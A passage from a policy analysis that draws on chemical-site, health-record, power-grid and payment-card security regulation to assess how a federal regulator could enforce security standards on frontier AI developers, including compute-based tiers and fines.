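Congress never made CFATS permanent. The programme began under a clause in a 2006 spending act. Congress extended it for four years in 2014 and for another fifteen months in January 2019, and further extensions kept it running until July 2023. That month the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. An attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed on 26 July, just before the recess (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023), and the programme's authority ended two days later.

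The main opponent was Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky. According to 3E, a chemical compliance company, he cited a GAO audit to argue that CFATS burdened small companies and duplicated other programmes. That audit, *Chemical Security* (2021), found that eight other federal programmes had requirements or guidance matching at least half of the 18 standards, and that at least 550 of the 3,300 CFATS sites came under another programme. However, as many as five in six sites came under no other programme.

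The regulated companies mostly wanted the law back. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports that 96 percent of the trade association's member companies supported restoring CFATS in a January 2024 survey. A distributors' association whose members are nearly all small businesses also supported it, which weakens Paul's first argument. But these companies had already paid for their fences and cameras, and would benefit from a rule that made competitors do the same. An industry that has yet to pay for such security may be less supportive.

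After the lapse, CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans, according to a notice on its website. Bloomberg Government reported in *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* that about 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme, ChemLock. It had started as a pilot in 2021 and offered free site assessments, exercises and training. Murray called ChemLock "in no way a replacement for CFATS". She estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months after the lapse, and the government did not know which ones.

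The voluntary programme then shrank as well. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, after the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. CISA also dropped most on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One company said its CISA contact had once brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when an illegal campfire spread to the chemical company's perimeter fence.

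After the lapse, companies missed the watchlist checks most. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for facilities to have their staff screened voluntarily. DHS refused, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources it would need. Congress had not restored the programme by then, more than three years after it lapsed.

### What the lapse can show

Governments rarely switch thousands of sites from mandatory security rules to voluntary ones, and the change could have been a useful experiment. But CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security. When GAO asked for the old inspection records, it found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. Sites that ask for a ChemLock assessment are probably more careful than those that don't, so their results would be weak evidence about the rest. A few years without a terrorist attack would also prove little, because such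 attacks are rare.

Since the law lapsed, the government no longer knows where the dangerous chemicals are, because sites don't have to report them, and it can't order a careless company to fix anything. The watchlist checks also ended, and CISA says it has no explicit authority to bring them back in their old form. The checks may not need a mandatory programme, though, since GAO thinks CISA could offer them to companies that want them, with new authority from Congress if necessary. The staff cuts of 2025 also make it harder to compare the mandatory and voluntary approaches, since a mandatory programme might have suffered them too.

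Companies have probably kept much of what they built under CFATS, such as fences, but training and alarm monitoring are easier to neglect once inspections stop. AI security depends more on ongoing work, such as patching software and reviewing who has access, and developers keep building new systems for new models. Their security could therefore slip faster than a chemical plant's if mandatory rules disappeared.

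Congress could avoid a repeat by giving an AI security regulator permanent authority, as the NRC has. A permanent law might outlive its usefulness in such a fast-moving field, but an expiry date would do more good on the technical guidance than on the power to enforce it. If the CFATS cybersecurity guidance had expired every two years, officials would have had to review it by 2011. The regulator would also need steady funding, since permanent authority wouldn't have saved CISA's chemical security staff. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and the few developers of frontier models could easily afford similar fees.

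## Health records: flexible rules with few inspectors

DHS struggled to review security plans from a few thousand chemical sites. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees more than a million organisations that handle medical records, through its security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HHS lets each organisation assess its own risks and choose many of its own safeguards. The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces these rules as well as civil rights law, and it had 91 investigators in 2023.

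### What the Security Rule requires

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to health insurers, providers that bill electronically, and the clearinghouses that pass claims between them. Most of these organisations had to comply from April 2005. In 2009 Congress extended the rule to their "business associates", such as billing companies and software suppliers. The rule also covers many employers' health plans, including those of some retailers. *HHS' Office for Civil Rights Settles Ransomware Investigation with Health Plan* (2026) describes a settlement with the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a chain of novelty stores.

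Each organisation must begin with a risk analysis, in which it lists all the electronic health information it holds, identifies what could go wrong, and judges how likely and harmful each event would be. It must then reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level, and may consider its size, technical abilities and costs in doing so.

The rule divides specific safeguards into "required" and "addressable". Every organisation must adopt the required ones, such as a separate login for each user. An addressable safeguard, such as encrypting stored records, is mandatory only if it is reasonable and appropriate for that organisation. An organisation that decides against it must write down why and use an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable. But a clinic could skip encryption for weak reasons, and nobody would read them unless something went wrong.

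An organisation must tell the people affected by a breach within 60 days of discovering it. It must also tell HHS, which publishes a list of every breach affecting 500 or more people. These duties apply only to "unsecured" information, so an organisation that loses properly encrypted records doesn't have to report the loss. That gives it a reason to encrypt even where the Security Rule leaves it a choice. Developers of frontier AI would have a similar incentive if a law made them disclose thefts of model weights but exempted encrypted copies whose keys were safe.

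Fines fall into tiers based on how much the organisation was to blame. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) raised the fines by about 2.6 percent in January 2026. The law sets the same annual cap in every tier for repeated violations of the same requirement, but since 2019 HHS has chosen to apply lower caps to the first three tiers.

| Degree of blame | Fine per violation | Annual cap in law | Annual cap HHS applies |
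|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | about $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

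Fines can add up because an organisation can break several requirements over several years. In 2018 the insurer Anthem paid a then-record $16 million after hackers stole the records of almost 79 million people, or about 20 cents a person. Fines of that size could ruin a small clinic but would barely affect a leading AI developer, so an AI security law would need to tie fines to revenue.

### What the auditors found

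For years HHS relied mostly on organisations' own assessments and investigated when it received a complaint or a breach report. In 2009 Congress told it to carry out periodic audits as well. Its Office for Civil Rights visited 115 organisations in a pilot that ended in 2012, and audited another 207 by correspondence in 2016 and 2017.

The office described the second round in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). The office sorted providers, insurers and clearinghouses by type, size and location, and drew 166 at random. It also drew 41 business associates from lists those organisations supplied. Each had ten business days to upload its documents, and auditors rated every requirement from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). The auditors tested 63 of the 166 on security and the rest on privacy and breach notices.

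Only 9 of the 63 (14 percent) had a risk analysis that substantially met the requirement, and none earned the top rating. Nearly all (94 percent) failed on risk management. Business associates did little better. Some organisations sent irrelevant documents, including a conflict-of-interest form and a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template manuals they had never adapted, or assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule.

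The auditors judged paperwork, so a hospital with good defences and poor records would have failed. But the sample probably made the industry look better than it was, because the office checked whether it was already investigating the organisations it drew. The pilot had found the same weaknesses four years earlier. Mitch and colleagues reasonably take the results as evidence against relying on self-assessment, and the Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors who vouched for their own security. However, they also describe HIPAA enforcement as relying on "unannounced, random audits", which is an overstatement, because the organisations received notice and the office carried out no audits for years after 2017.

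The department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, was harsher. Its report *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the audits had covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in the civil rights office's own audit protocol. Two of the eight concerned security, and both were about risk paperwork. The audits hadn't checked technical safeguards, such as access controls, or physical ones, such as locks on server rooms. The auditors found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but the civil rights office opened follow-up reviews of only three and didn't make the others fix their problems.

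The office replied that it couldn't. It read the law as letting an organisation pay a fine instead of correcting a fault, and had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The inspectors answered that paying a fine doesn't end the duty to comply. By July 2026 the Office of Inspector General had closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to audit technical and physical safeguards. It had closed the fourth, on making sure organisations correct their faults, as unimplemented. An AI security law could avoid this dispute by stating that the regulator may order a developer to fix a weakness, whether or not the developer also pays a fine.

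### More breaches and fewer investigators

The Office for Civil Rights blamed its budget for the lack of audits. Its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, from 130 to 91, with a low of 60 in 2022. Over the same period, complaints, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401 a year, or from about 88 per investigator to about 510. The office's budget stayed at around $38 million from 2018 to 2020, according to Healthcare Dive.

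Large breaches also became more common, rising 87 percent between 2016 and 2022 according to the inspectors. The office told them that reports had risen from 2 in 2010 to 721 in 2023, but that comparison is less fair because organisations had only just begun reporting in 2010. The office reviews every breach that affects 500 or more people, so the increase left even less time to check organisations that hadn't yet had one.

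The staff cuts help explain why HHS usually learned of weak security only after an intruder had exploited it. They didn't necessarily cause the breaches, since ransomware gangs were attacking organisations of every kind in those years and hospitals had moved their records onto computers.

### Change Healthcare

The worst case was the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth. Change processed about 15 billion transactions a year and handled roughly one in three American patient records. On 12 February criminals used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote-access portals, which didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. They copied data between 17 and 20 February and encrypted Change's systems with ransomware on 21 February.

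UnitedHealth disconnected Change to contain the attack, and much of American health care lost its billing system. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and doctors couldn't get paid. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth lent providers billions of dollars to keep them running. It also paid a $22 million ransom, which did not secure the stolen data. The breach affected about 193 million people.

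The intruders could harm hospitals without breaking into their systems, because so many organisations depended on Change and had no quick substitute. Customers of a frontier AI developer could be exposed in the same way if an attacker sabotaged its models or forced it to shut them down.

Change's weakness is also hard to blame on a lack of money. UnitedHealth, which bought Change in 2022, had revenue of about $372 billion in 2023, and the attack cost it around $3 billion in 2024, far more than multifactor login would have. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that company policy already required multifactor login on systems facing the internet, but UnitedHealth was still upgrading Change's older technology. An auditor reading documents would have seen a good policy and missed the hole that a tester would have found by trying the login page. A rich AI company can also fail to apply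 its own security policy, especially when it buys another firm or builds new systems in a hurry.

### Small practices and the 2021 law

Mitch and colleagues report that many small medical practices struggled to complete a risk analysis because they had no security specialist and found the rules complicated. HHS gave them templates and an interactive tool. Some hired outside firms, but the auditors found that these firms' analyses often fell short too. Of the 53 organisations that responded to the auditors' draft results on risk management, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents.

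Guidance did help some of them. One small provider showed the auditors an inadequate analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015. But a small AI company with a dangerous model could not safely take five years to learn how to assess its risks. A short list of mandatory measures may work better for such companies than telling them to analyse their own risks.

Congress tried to encourage better security with a law that took effect in January 2021. When HHS considers a fine or an audit, it must take into account whether the organisation has had "recognised security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An organisation that can prove it used recognised practices may get a smaller fine, an early end to an audit or lighter terms in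 a settlement. The law doesn't provide immunity, and it bars HHS from raising a fine because an organisation lacked such practices.

The idea is sensible, but a clinic that expects no audit gains little from the promise of a shorter one. AI developers would have more reason to respond to a similar offer if a regulator inspected each of them every year.

### The stalled rewrite

In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule. It would abolish the addressable category and make nearly every safeguard mandatory. Organisations would have to encrypt health information, use multifactor login, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and test their defences with simulated attacks every year. They would also need a plan to restore critical systems within 72 hours. Several of these measures address the failures at Change.

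HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 percent. Hospital and medical groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would overburden small and rural providers, left too little time to comply and ignored the 2021 law.

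Software makers raised a narrower objection in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The proposed HIPAA rule calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming the standards or sources. Such wording keeps a regulation from going out of date, but it leaves companies unsure what they have to do. An AI security rule could name a body whose current guidance sets the standard, so that the standard could change without a new regulation.

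The existing Security Rule remains in force. In July 2026 HHS moved its rewrite of the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and delayed the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), from the law firm Clark Hill, notes that these dates are estimates and don't bind the department.

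HHS could still revive the proposal. In November 2026, it issued a separate update to HIPAA's privacy rules, almost six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The update had sat dormant throughout the Biden administration, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). At the same pace, the security rewrite would become final in December 2030. The rewrite wouldn't supply more inspectors, and organisations would have to audit their own compliance every year, so HHS would again rely heavily on self-assessment.

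### A handful of developers instead of a million

Flexible rules fail when nobody checks whether organisations follow them, and HIPAA provides some of the clearest evidence. At its 2016 and 2017 pace, HHS would need nearly 10,000 years to audit a million organisations once each. Flexibility may not have been the only fault, because many organisations might also have ignored a strict rule that nobody checked.

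Frontier AI doesn't have that problem. The same 207 audits would be enough to audit each of ten developers about 20 times, so a regulator could test their systems as well as read their policies.

If the rules also covered developers' suppliers, as HIPAA covers business associates, the regulator would have more companies to check. Including some suppliers may be justified, since the outsiders who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 came from data-labelling contractors. The regulator could limit the work by inspecting only suppliers that can reach model weights or restricted models, and holding developers responsible for the rest.

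## Electricity and payment cards: standards written by industry

Electric utilities and credit card companies wrote common standards for their industries. Utilities followed theirs unevenly, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to make them enforceable. The card companies have never needed a federal law, because a shop that ignores their rules can lose the ability to take cards. A consortium of AI developers could also write good standards, but it would need a way to make its members follow them.

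### From peer pressure to law

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Utilities had linked their networks to share power, which let one company's fault spread to its neighbours. In 1968, on the advice of federal regulators, the utilities founded a council to agree on common operating rules. The council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), could not punish anyone. It relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that now supervises NERC.

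Peer pressure weakened in the 1990s, when the government opened the industry to competition. A NERC panel concluded in 1997 that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC and the industry agreed on a draft law, which NERC's board approved in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, while a software fault kept control-room alarms from sounding. The resulting blackout affected more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. According to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's rules had contributed directly to the blackout.

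Even then, compliance stayed voluntary for nearly four more years. NERC turned its policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005, but could only expect companies to follow them "as a matter of good utility practice", according to NERC's *Milestones* (2014). In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which adopted the industry's draft almost word for word. Standards still needed FERC's approval to become binding, and FERC approved the first ones in 2007.

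Utilities had a stronger reason to police each other than AI developers do, because a neighbour's mistake could black out a utility's own customers. Voluntary rules still failed once utilities had to compete, and AI developers have competed from the start. But the utilities had an agreed text ready when Congress was finally willing to act, and AI developers could prepare one too.

### Who does what on the grid

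The 2005 law follows a model from the stock market, where exchanges discipline their own members under federal supervision. Industry specialists draft each standard through NERC, which publishes it for comment and puts it to a vote of utilities, power producers and other interested groups. If NERC's board adopts the standard, FERC can either approve it, which makes it binding across the continental United States, or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC proposed.

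NERC determines who has to comply by registering companies according to what they do, such as owning a power station or operating transmission lines. Each standard lists the functions it covers. A company can appeal its registration within NERC and then to FERC. The register usually holds 1,200 to 1,400 companies but recently passed 1,800, after FERC pushed NERC to add more owners of wind and solar plants.

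Small companies are mostly exempt, but NERC can register any that matter to the reliability of the grid. A similar clause would be useful in AI, where a developer might build a dangerous model with less computing power than regulators anticipated.

NERC delegates most of the checking to six regional organisations. They audit companies, carry out spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. They can also impose fines, which a company can appeal to FERC. FERC approves NERC's budget, and the law spreads the cost among electricity users, so NERC doesn't depend on Congress for annual funding as the chemical programme did.

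The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations. Actual fines are far smaller. In January 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of NERC's security standards, 13 of them serious, SecurityWeek reported. The previous record was $2.7 million, according to the law firm Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*.

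The $10 million fine comes to about $79,000 per violation, or 5 percent of the maximum daily fine the law now allows. NERC withheld the company's name, but the press identified it as Duke Energy. Duke's revenue was then about $24 billion a year, so the fine equalled roughly four hours of sales.

NERC and FERC usually don't disclose the names of utilities they fine, to encourage companies to report their own violations and to avoid showing attackers which utilities are vulnerable. The law firm Willkie's *Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019) notes that names come out only through leaks or freedom of information requests. But with small fines and no publicity, a utility has little to fear from breaking the rules. A similar body for AI would struggle to keep names secret, because outsiders could often guess which of the few developers it had fined.

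### Gaps in the grid's cybersecurity rules

In 2019 GAO compared the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards with the leading federal guidance, the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standards fully covered access control, partly covered data security and supply chains, and did not address risk management strategy. GAO also criticised the threshold above which companies must follow the full set of rules, because FERC had approved it without considering a simultaneous attack on many smaller sites.

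Mitch and colleagues take the mismatch with NIST's framework as a sign that standards written by industry may be less strict than government ones. The mismatch is weak evidence, because the framework is voluntary guidance for private companies and a federal regulator had approved the industry-written standards.

The time it took to fix the gaps is a more serious problem. In June 2024, NERC submitted a standard on monitoring activity inside companies' networks. FERC approved another, on coordinated attacks, in March 2026, more than six years after GAO's report. The industry's drafting process caused only part of the delay, because FERC took three years just to collect and review public comments. If AI developers wrote standards that a regulator then had to approve, the law would need to set deadlines for both.

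### How the card standard works

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council to write common rules for everyone who handles card data. Its main standard, the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), has 12 requirements covering areas such as network security, stored data, access control, testing and staff policies.

Most of the rules are prescriptive, which works because a bakery and an airline handle the same kind of card data. A company that can't follow a rule as written may use an alternative if it shows that the alternative achieves the same goal. For example, a shop whose old software can't meet a password rule might propose isolating that software from the rest of its network.

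The checks on a merchant depend on how many card payments it takes (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020). Every merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security, and a scanning company probes its systems over the internet every three months. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year also need an on-site audit by an accredited assessor, as do some with more than one million. The most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to only 31 of the technical ones.

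Banks and card networks enforce the standard through contracts. A shop sends its results to the bank that handles its card payments, and must comply to keep its account. The bank must show the card networks that it complies too, or it risks losing its membership. If criminals steal card data from a shop that broke the rules, a network may fine the shop. No federal law requires any of this, although a few states, including Nevada and Minnesota, refer to PCI DSS in their laws.

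### Certificates for an insecure shop

In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which had a PCI DSS certificate. To test how reliable such certificates are, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop that worked except for its fake payment system. They gave it 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They then tested six scanning services, four of them approved by the PCI council. After the first scan they fixed only what each service told them to fix, then had the shop scanned again to see if it would pass.

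All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best approved scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with seven still in place. The other three approved scanners, two of which used the same scanning engine, found 16 or 17 and left at least 15 in place. None of the six services found either of the login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the shop's database, a common way to steal customer records.

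All six scanning services found that the database was open to connections from the internet. Under the council's guidance, a site with this flaw should fail automatically, but only two of the services required a fix.

The researchers then examined 1,203 live shops, using 17 tests that wouldn't disrupt them. They found that 1,031 shops, or 86 percent, had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The shops had presumably passed their scans, but the researchers couldn't confirm this, and banks may have let some operate without passing.

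The 86 percent figure also overstates how uniformly dangerous the shops were. The most common of these flaws, at 760 shops, was running code from other companies' servers without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to compromise one of those servers. Only 59 shops left their database open to connections from the internet, and 169 did not force encryption for sensitive information. The tests date from 2019, and the council has since revised the standard.

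Scanning companies have a reason to be lenient, because a merchant that keeps failing may switch to a more lenient company. The PCI council tries to counter this by testing scanning companies before it approves them and removing some after complaints. The researchers urged it to keep changing the tests so that the companies can't learn the answers. Auditors hired by the AI developers they audit would have the same reason to be lenient.

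An AI consortium could test its assessors in a similar way, by planting flaws in a mock developer's network and accrediting only those who find them. It could also choose the assessor for each developer and collect the fee itself, so that assessors would not lose business by being strict.

### What gives an industry body power

Mitch and colleagues conclude from NERC and PCI DSS that industry regimes depend on "government-authorized powers" to enforce their rules. That is true of NERC, but PCI DSS rests mainly on private contracts. In their own comparison of the regimes, they attribute the card standard to the PCI council and not to any statute. Courts can enforce these contracts like any other commercial agreement, but the stronger threat to a shop is losing the ability to accept card payments, which few shops could survive.

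Enforcement also depends on who writes the rules. Merchants advise the PCI council, but the card networks created it and can impose its standard because merchants need them. Before 2005, NERC was an association of equals, and no member had much power to make another comply. A consortium of AI developers would look more like the early NERC unless companies that developers depend on supported it.

Those companies would also need a reason to use their power. Card networks have one because fraud costs the card business money. Federal law helped create that incentive by limiting a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which leaves banks and merchants with most of the loss. A developer's suppliers and customers, like the developer itself, would bear little of the damage from a stolen model, so they have less reason to insist on strong security.

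Cloud computing companies come closest to the position of the card networks. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and a cloud company could require a security certificate in the rental contract. Losing that computing power could stop a developer from training new models and selling access to existing ones. A cloud company also runs machines that hold the model weights, so it could check some of the protections itself.

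But a developer can spread its work over several clouds, so if one cloud company refused to serve it, it might just move to another. The company that refused would also lose a lot of revenue, because frontier developers are huge customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, which gives them an interest in protecting the models but also in keeping the developers in business. Google and Meta have their own data centres, so no cloud company could shut them out.

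Antitrust law is another obstacle. The big cloud companies build AI models themselves, and if they jointly refused to serve a rival, the rival could sue. The card industry reduces this risk by having the council write the standard while each network runs its own compliance programme, and cloud companies could do the same.

Chip suppliers could put pressure on developers that have their own data centres. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, including those that Google designs. Refusing to sell chips to a developer would hurt it if it needed to expand, but it would still have its models and could keep using the chips already in its data centres. Chip makers also have no particular knowledge of how well their customers guard model weights, so they would have to rely on a certificate from someone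 else.

Insurers have less power because a rich developer can go without a policy. The law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, and a similar requirement for AI developers would let insurers demand better security. Without one, insurers would have influence only if lenders or customers insisted on cover. Insurers also have no history of frontier model thefts to base premiums on.

Large customers such as banks can refuse to buy from a developer that lacks a certificate. Many companies already ask their software suppliers for a private audit report called SOC 2, one of the standards that AI developers' own security frameworks draw on. However, customers mostly want to protect their own data. A bank whose records are safe loses little if somebody copies the model, so it may not pay extra for a developer that guards its weights well. A leading developer could also probably survive losing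 any single customer.

These companies could put real pressure on a developer that rents its computing power and sells mainly to other businesses. They would have much less influence over Google, which has its own data centres, designs its own chips and earns large revenues outside AI. An industry body that relied on private pressure alone would therefore struggle to discipline some of the companies with the most capable models.

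## Federal regulation of AI developers

Unlike private contracts, a federal law could bind Google as firmly as it could a start-up that rents all its computing power. Mitch and colleagues sketch such a law, called SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment), and expect it to achieve more security than their other three approaches. Congress has passed nothing like it, though its members proposed several frontier AI laws in 2026. California and the European Union already impose some security duties on developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline.

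### How SAFE-AI would work

Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. CAISI is a Commerce Department body that tests models with their developers' consent. The new institute would write rules, inspect developers and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would decide major questions. This structure doesn't guarantee independence, since President Trump dismissed a member of the similarly structured Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

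A developer would first register its models through a secure website. It would report the estimated number of operations it used in training, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The number of operations would determine its tier.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Security plan against state hackers, regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
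| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Security plan for the baseline standards, yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, baseline standards, self-certification |

Developers in the top two tiers would look for weaknesses in their systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and then write a plan for meeting the standards. The baseline standards would be prescriptive. Tier 1 developers would also have to meet outcome-based standards, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from reaching, copying or altering the model weights.

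A developer would have to report a serious incident, such as a break-in or a theft of data, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would also submit regular network scans and a quarterly report on failed intrusions and how quickly its staff detect and respond to attacks. Inspectors would visit, interview security staff and executives, and compare the plan with what they found. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA, who already test defence contractors for free, would try to break in. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would forbid retaliation against them.

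These checks, in which a government team tries to steal the weights, are the strongest part of the design because they would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork. By comparison, HIPAA's auditors read documents, and security scanning companies certified an online shop full of deliberately planted flaws.

A developer that failed an audit would get a corrective action plan and have monthly calls with the regulator. It would have perhaps 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the institute could fine it, name it publicly, or halt its training or deployment of frontier models.

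Mitch and colleagues write that SAFE-AI would set the highest bar of their approaches, but they match its outcome-based standards to SL3 and SL4, which leaves out the top-priority state operations that define SL5. Their plan for federal purchasing sets a higher bar for models that handle secret data, which would have to meet SL5. Stopping at SL4 is still defensible, since the NRC doesn't require reactor operators to defend against foreign armies either.

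The baseline may also be too high for everyone else. The researchers suggest SL3, even for Tier 3, which has no lower limit, so a student who trained a tiny language model would need a second person's approval for sensitive actions. CFATS avoided this problem by setting a minimum quantity for each chemical. Leading developers would also need time to reach SL3, because most are probably between SL2 and SL3 today.

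### What training compute measures

Training compute is a convenient basis for tiers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator could check it against bills for chips and electricity. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

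operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, had 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Both would fall in Tier 2, so Meta would need a security plan and a yearly audit for a model that runs on a laptop, even though protecting its weights would achieve nothing because anyone can download them.

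The cost of reaching the thresholds differs greatly. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²³ operations would take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $140,000, which many start-ups and universities can afford. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million, counting only the successful run.

Tier 1 would therefore cover a small group of rich companies, while Tier 2 could cover a large part of the industry. The research group Epoch AI had counted 81 models above 10²³ operations by April 2024, and there are almost certainly hundreds now. Nobody outside the companies can count the models above 10²⁶ exactly, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute, but registration would give the government that number.

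Compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and would then drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. A model may also become more dangerous after training, when someone connects it to new tools or gives it more time to work on each problem.

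Tiers based on compute also leave out companies that hold a copy of the weights but don't train models, such as cloud companies and large customers. A thief could use their copies just as well as the developer's.

Compute would work better as a trigger for testing than as a measure of risk. A developer above a fairly low compute threshold would have to test what its model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and the results would determine how well it must guard the weights. Google already sets its recommended security levels by capability. A regulator would need to check the tests, since a developer would save money on security if it judged its own model harmless. The regulator would also need a power like NERC's to extend the rules to a small company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

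### What the fines would do

Mitch and colleagues propose fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as reporting an incident late, and $500,000 to $10 million for significant ones, such as repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. For critical violations, such as wilful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. In a footnote, they cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent.

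For a critical violation, the number of days until the fine reaches the cap is

(0.02 × revenue − $10 million) / $5 million

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would have a cap of $1 billion and reach it after 198 days. One with $2 billion would reach its $40 million cap after six days, and further delay would not increase the fine. For a company with less than $500 million, the cap is below the $10 million minimum fine for critical violations. A developer with $20 million in revenue could pay at most $400,000, less than even the minimum for a significant violation.

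The cap protects small companies from ruin, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous their models are. A company with no revenue would have a cap of zero, even if it had raised enough money to afford to train a powerful model. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and plans to sell nothing until it has built a superhuman AI. Congress could solve this by setting the maximum at a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is greater. European data protection law, which the researchers cite, does this with a fixed sum of €20 million and a 4 percent share of revenue.

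The daily fines are big enough to matter to large companies. In the invented example earlier in this comparison, society wanted a developer to spend $285 million more on security than it would choose to. A fine of $10 million plus $5 million a day would reach that amount after 55 days. But the fines start only after the regulator has found the fault and the developer has failed to carry out its corrective action plan, so a company that doesn't expect close scrutiny could still decide to put off the spending.

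Suspension is a stronger threat than a fine. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so an order to stop selling its models could cost it about 27 times the daily fine. A regulator might hesitate to give that order because it would also hurt every customer that relied on the models, as the shutdown of Change Healthcare hurt hospitals. Ordering the developer to stop training its next model would put pressure on it without cutting off its customers.

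### The FRONTIER Act

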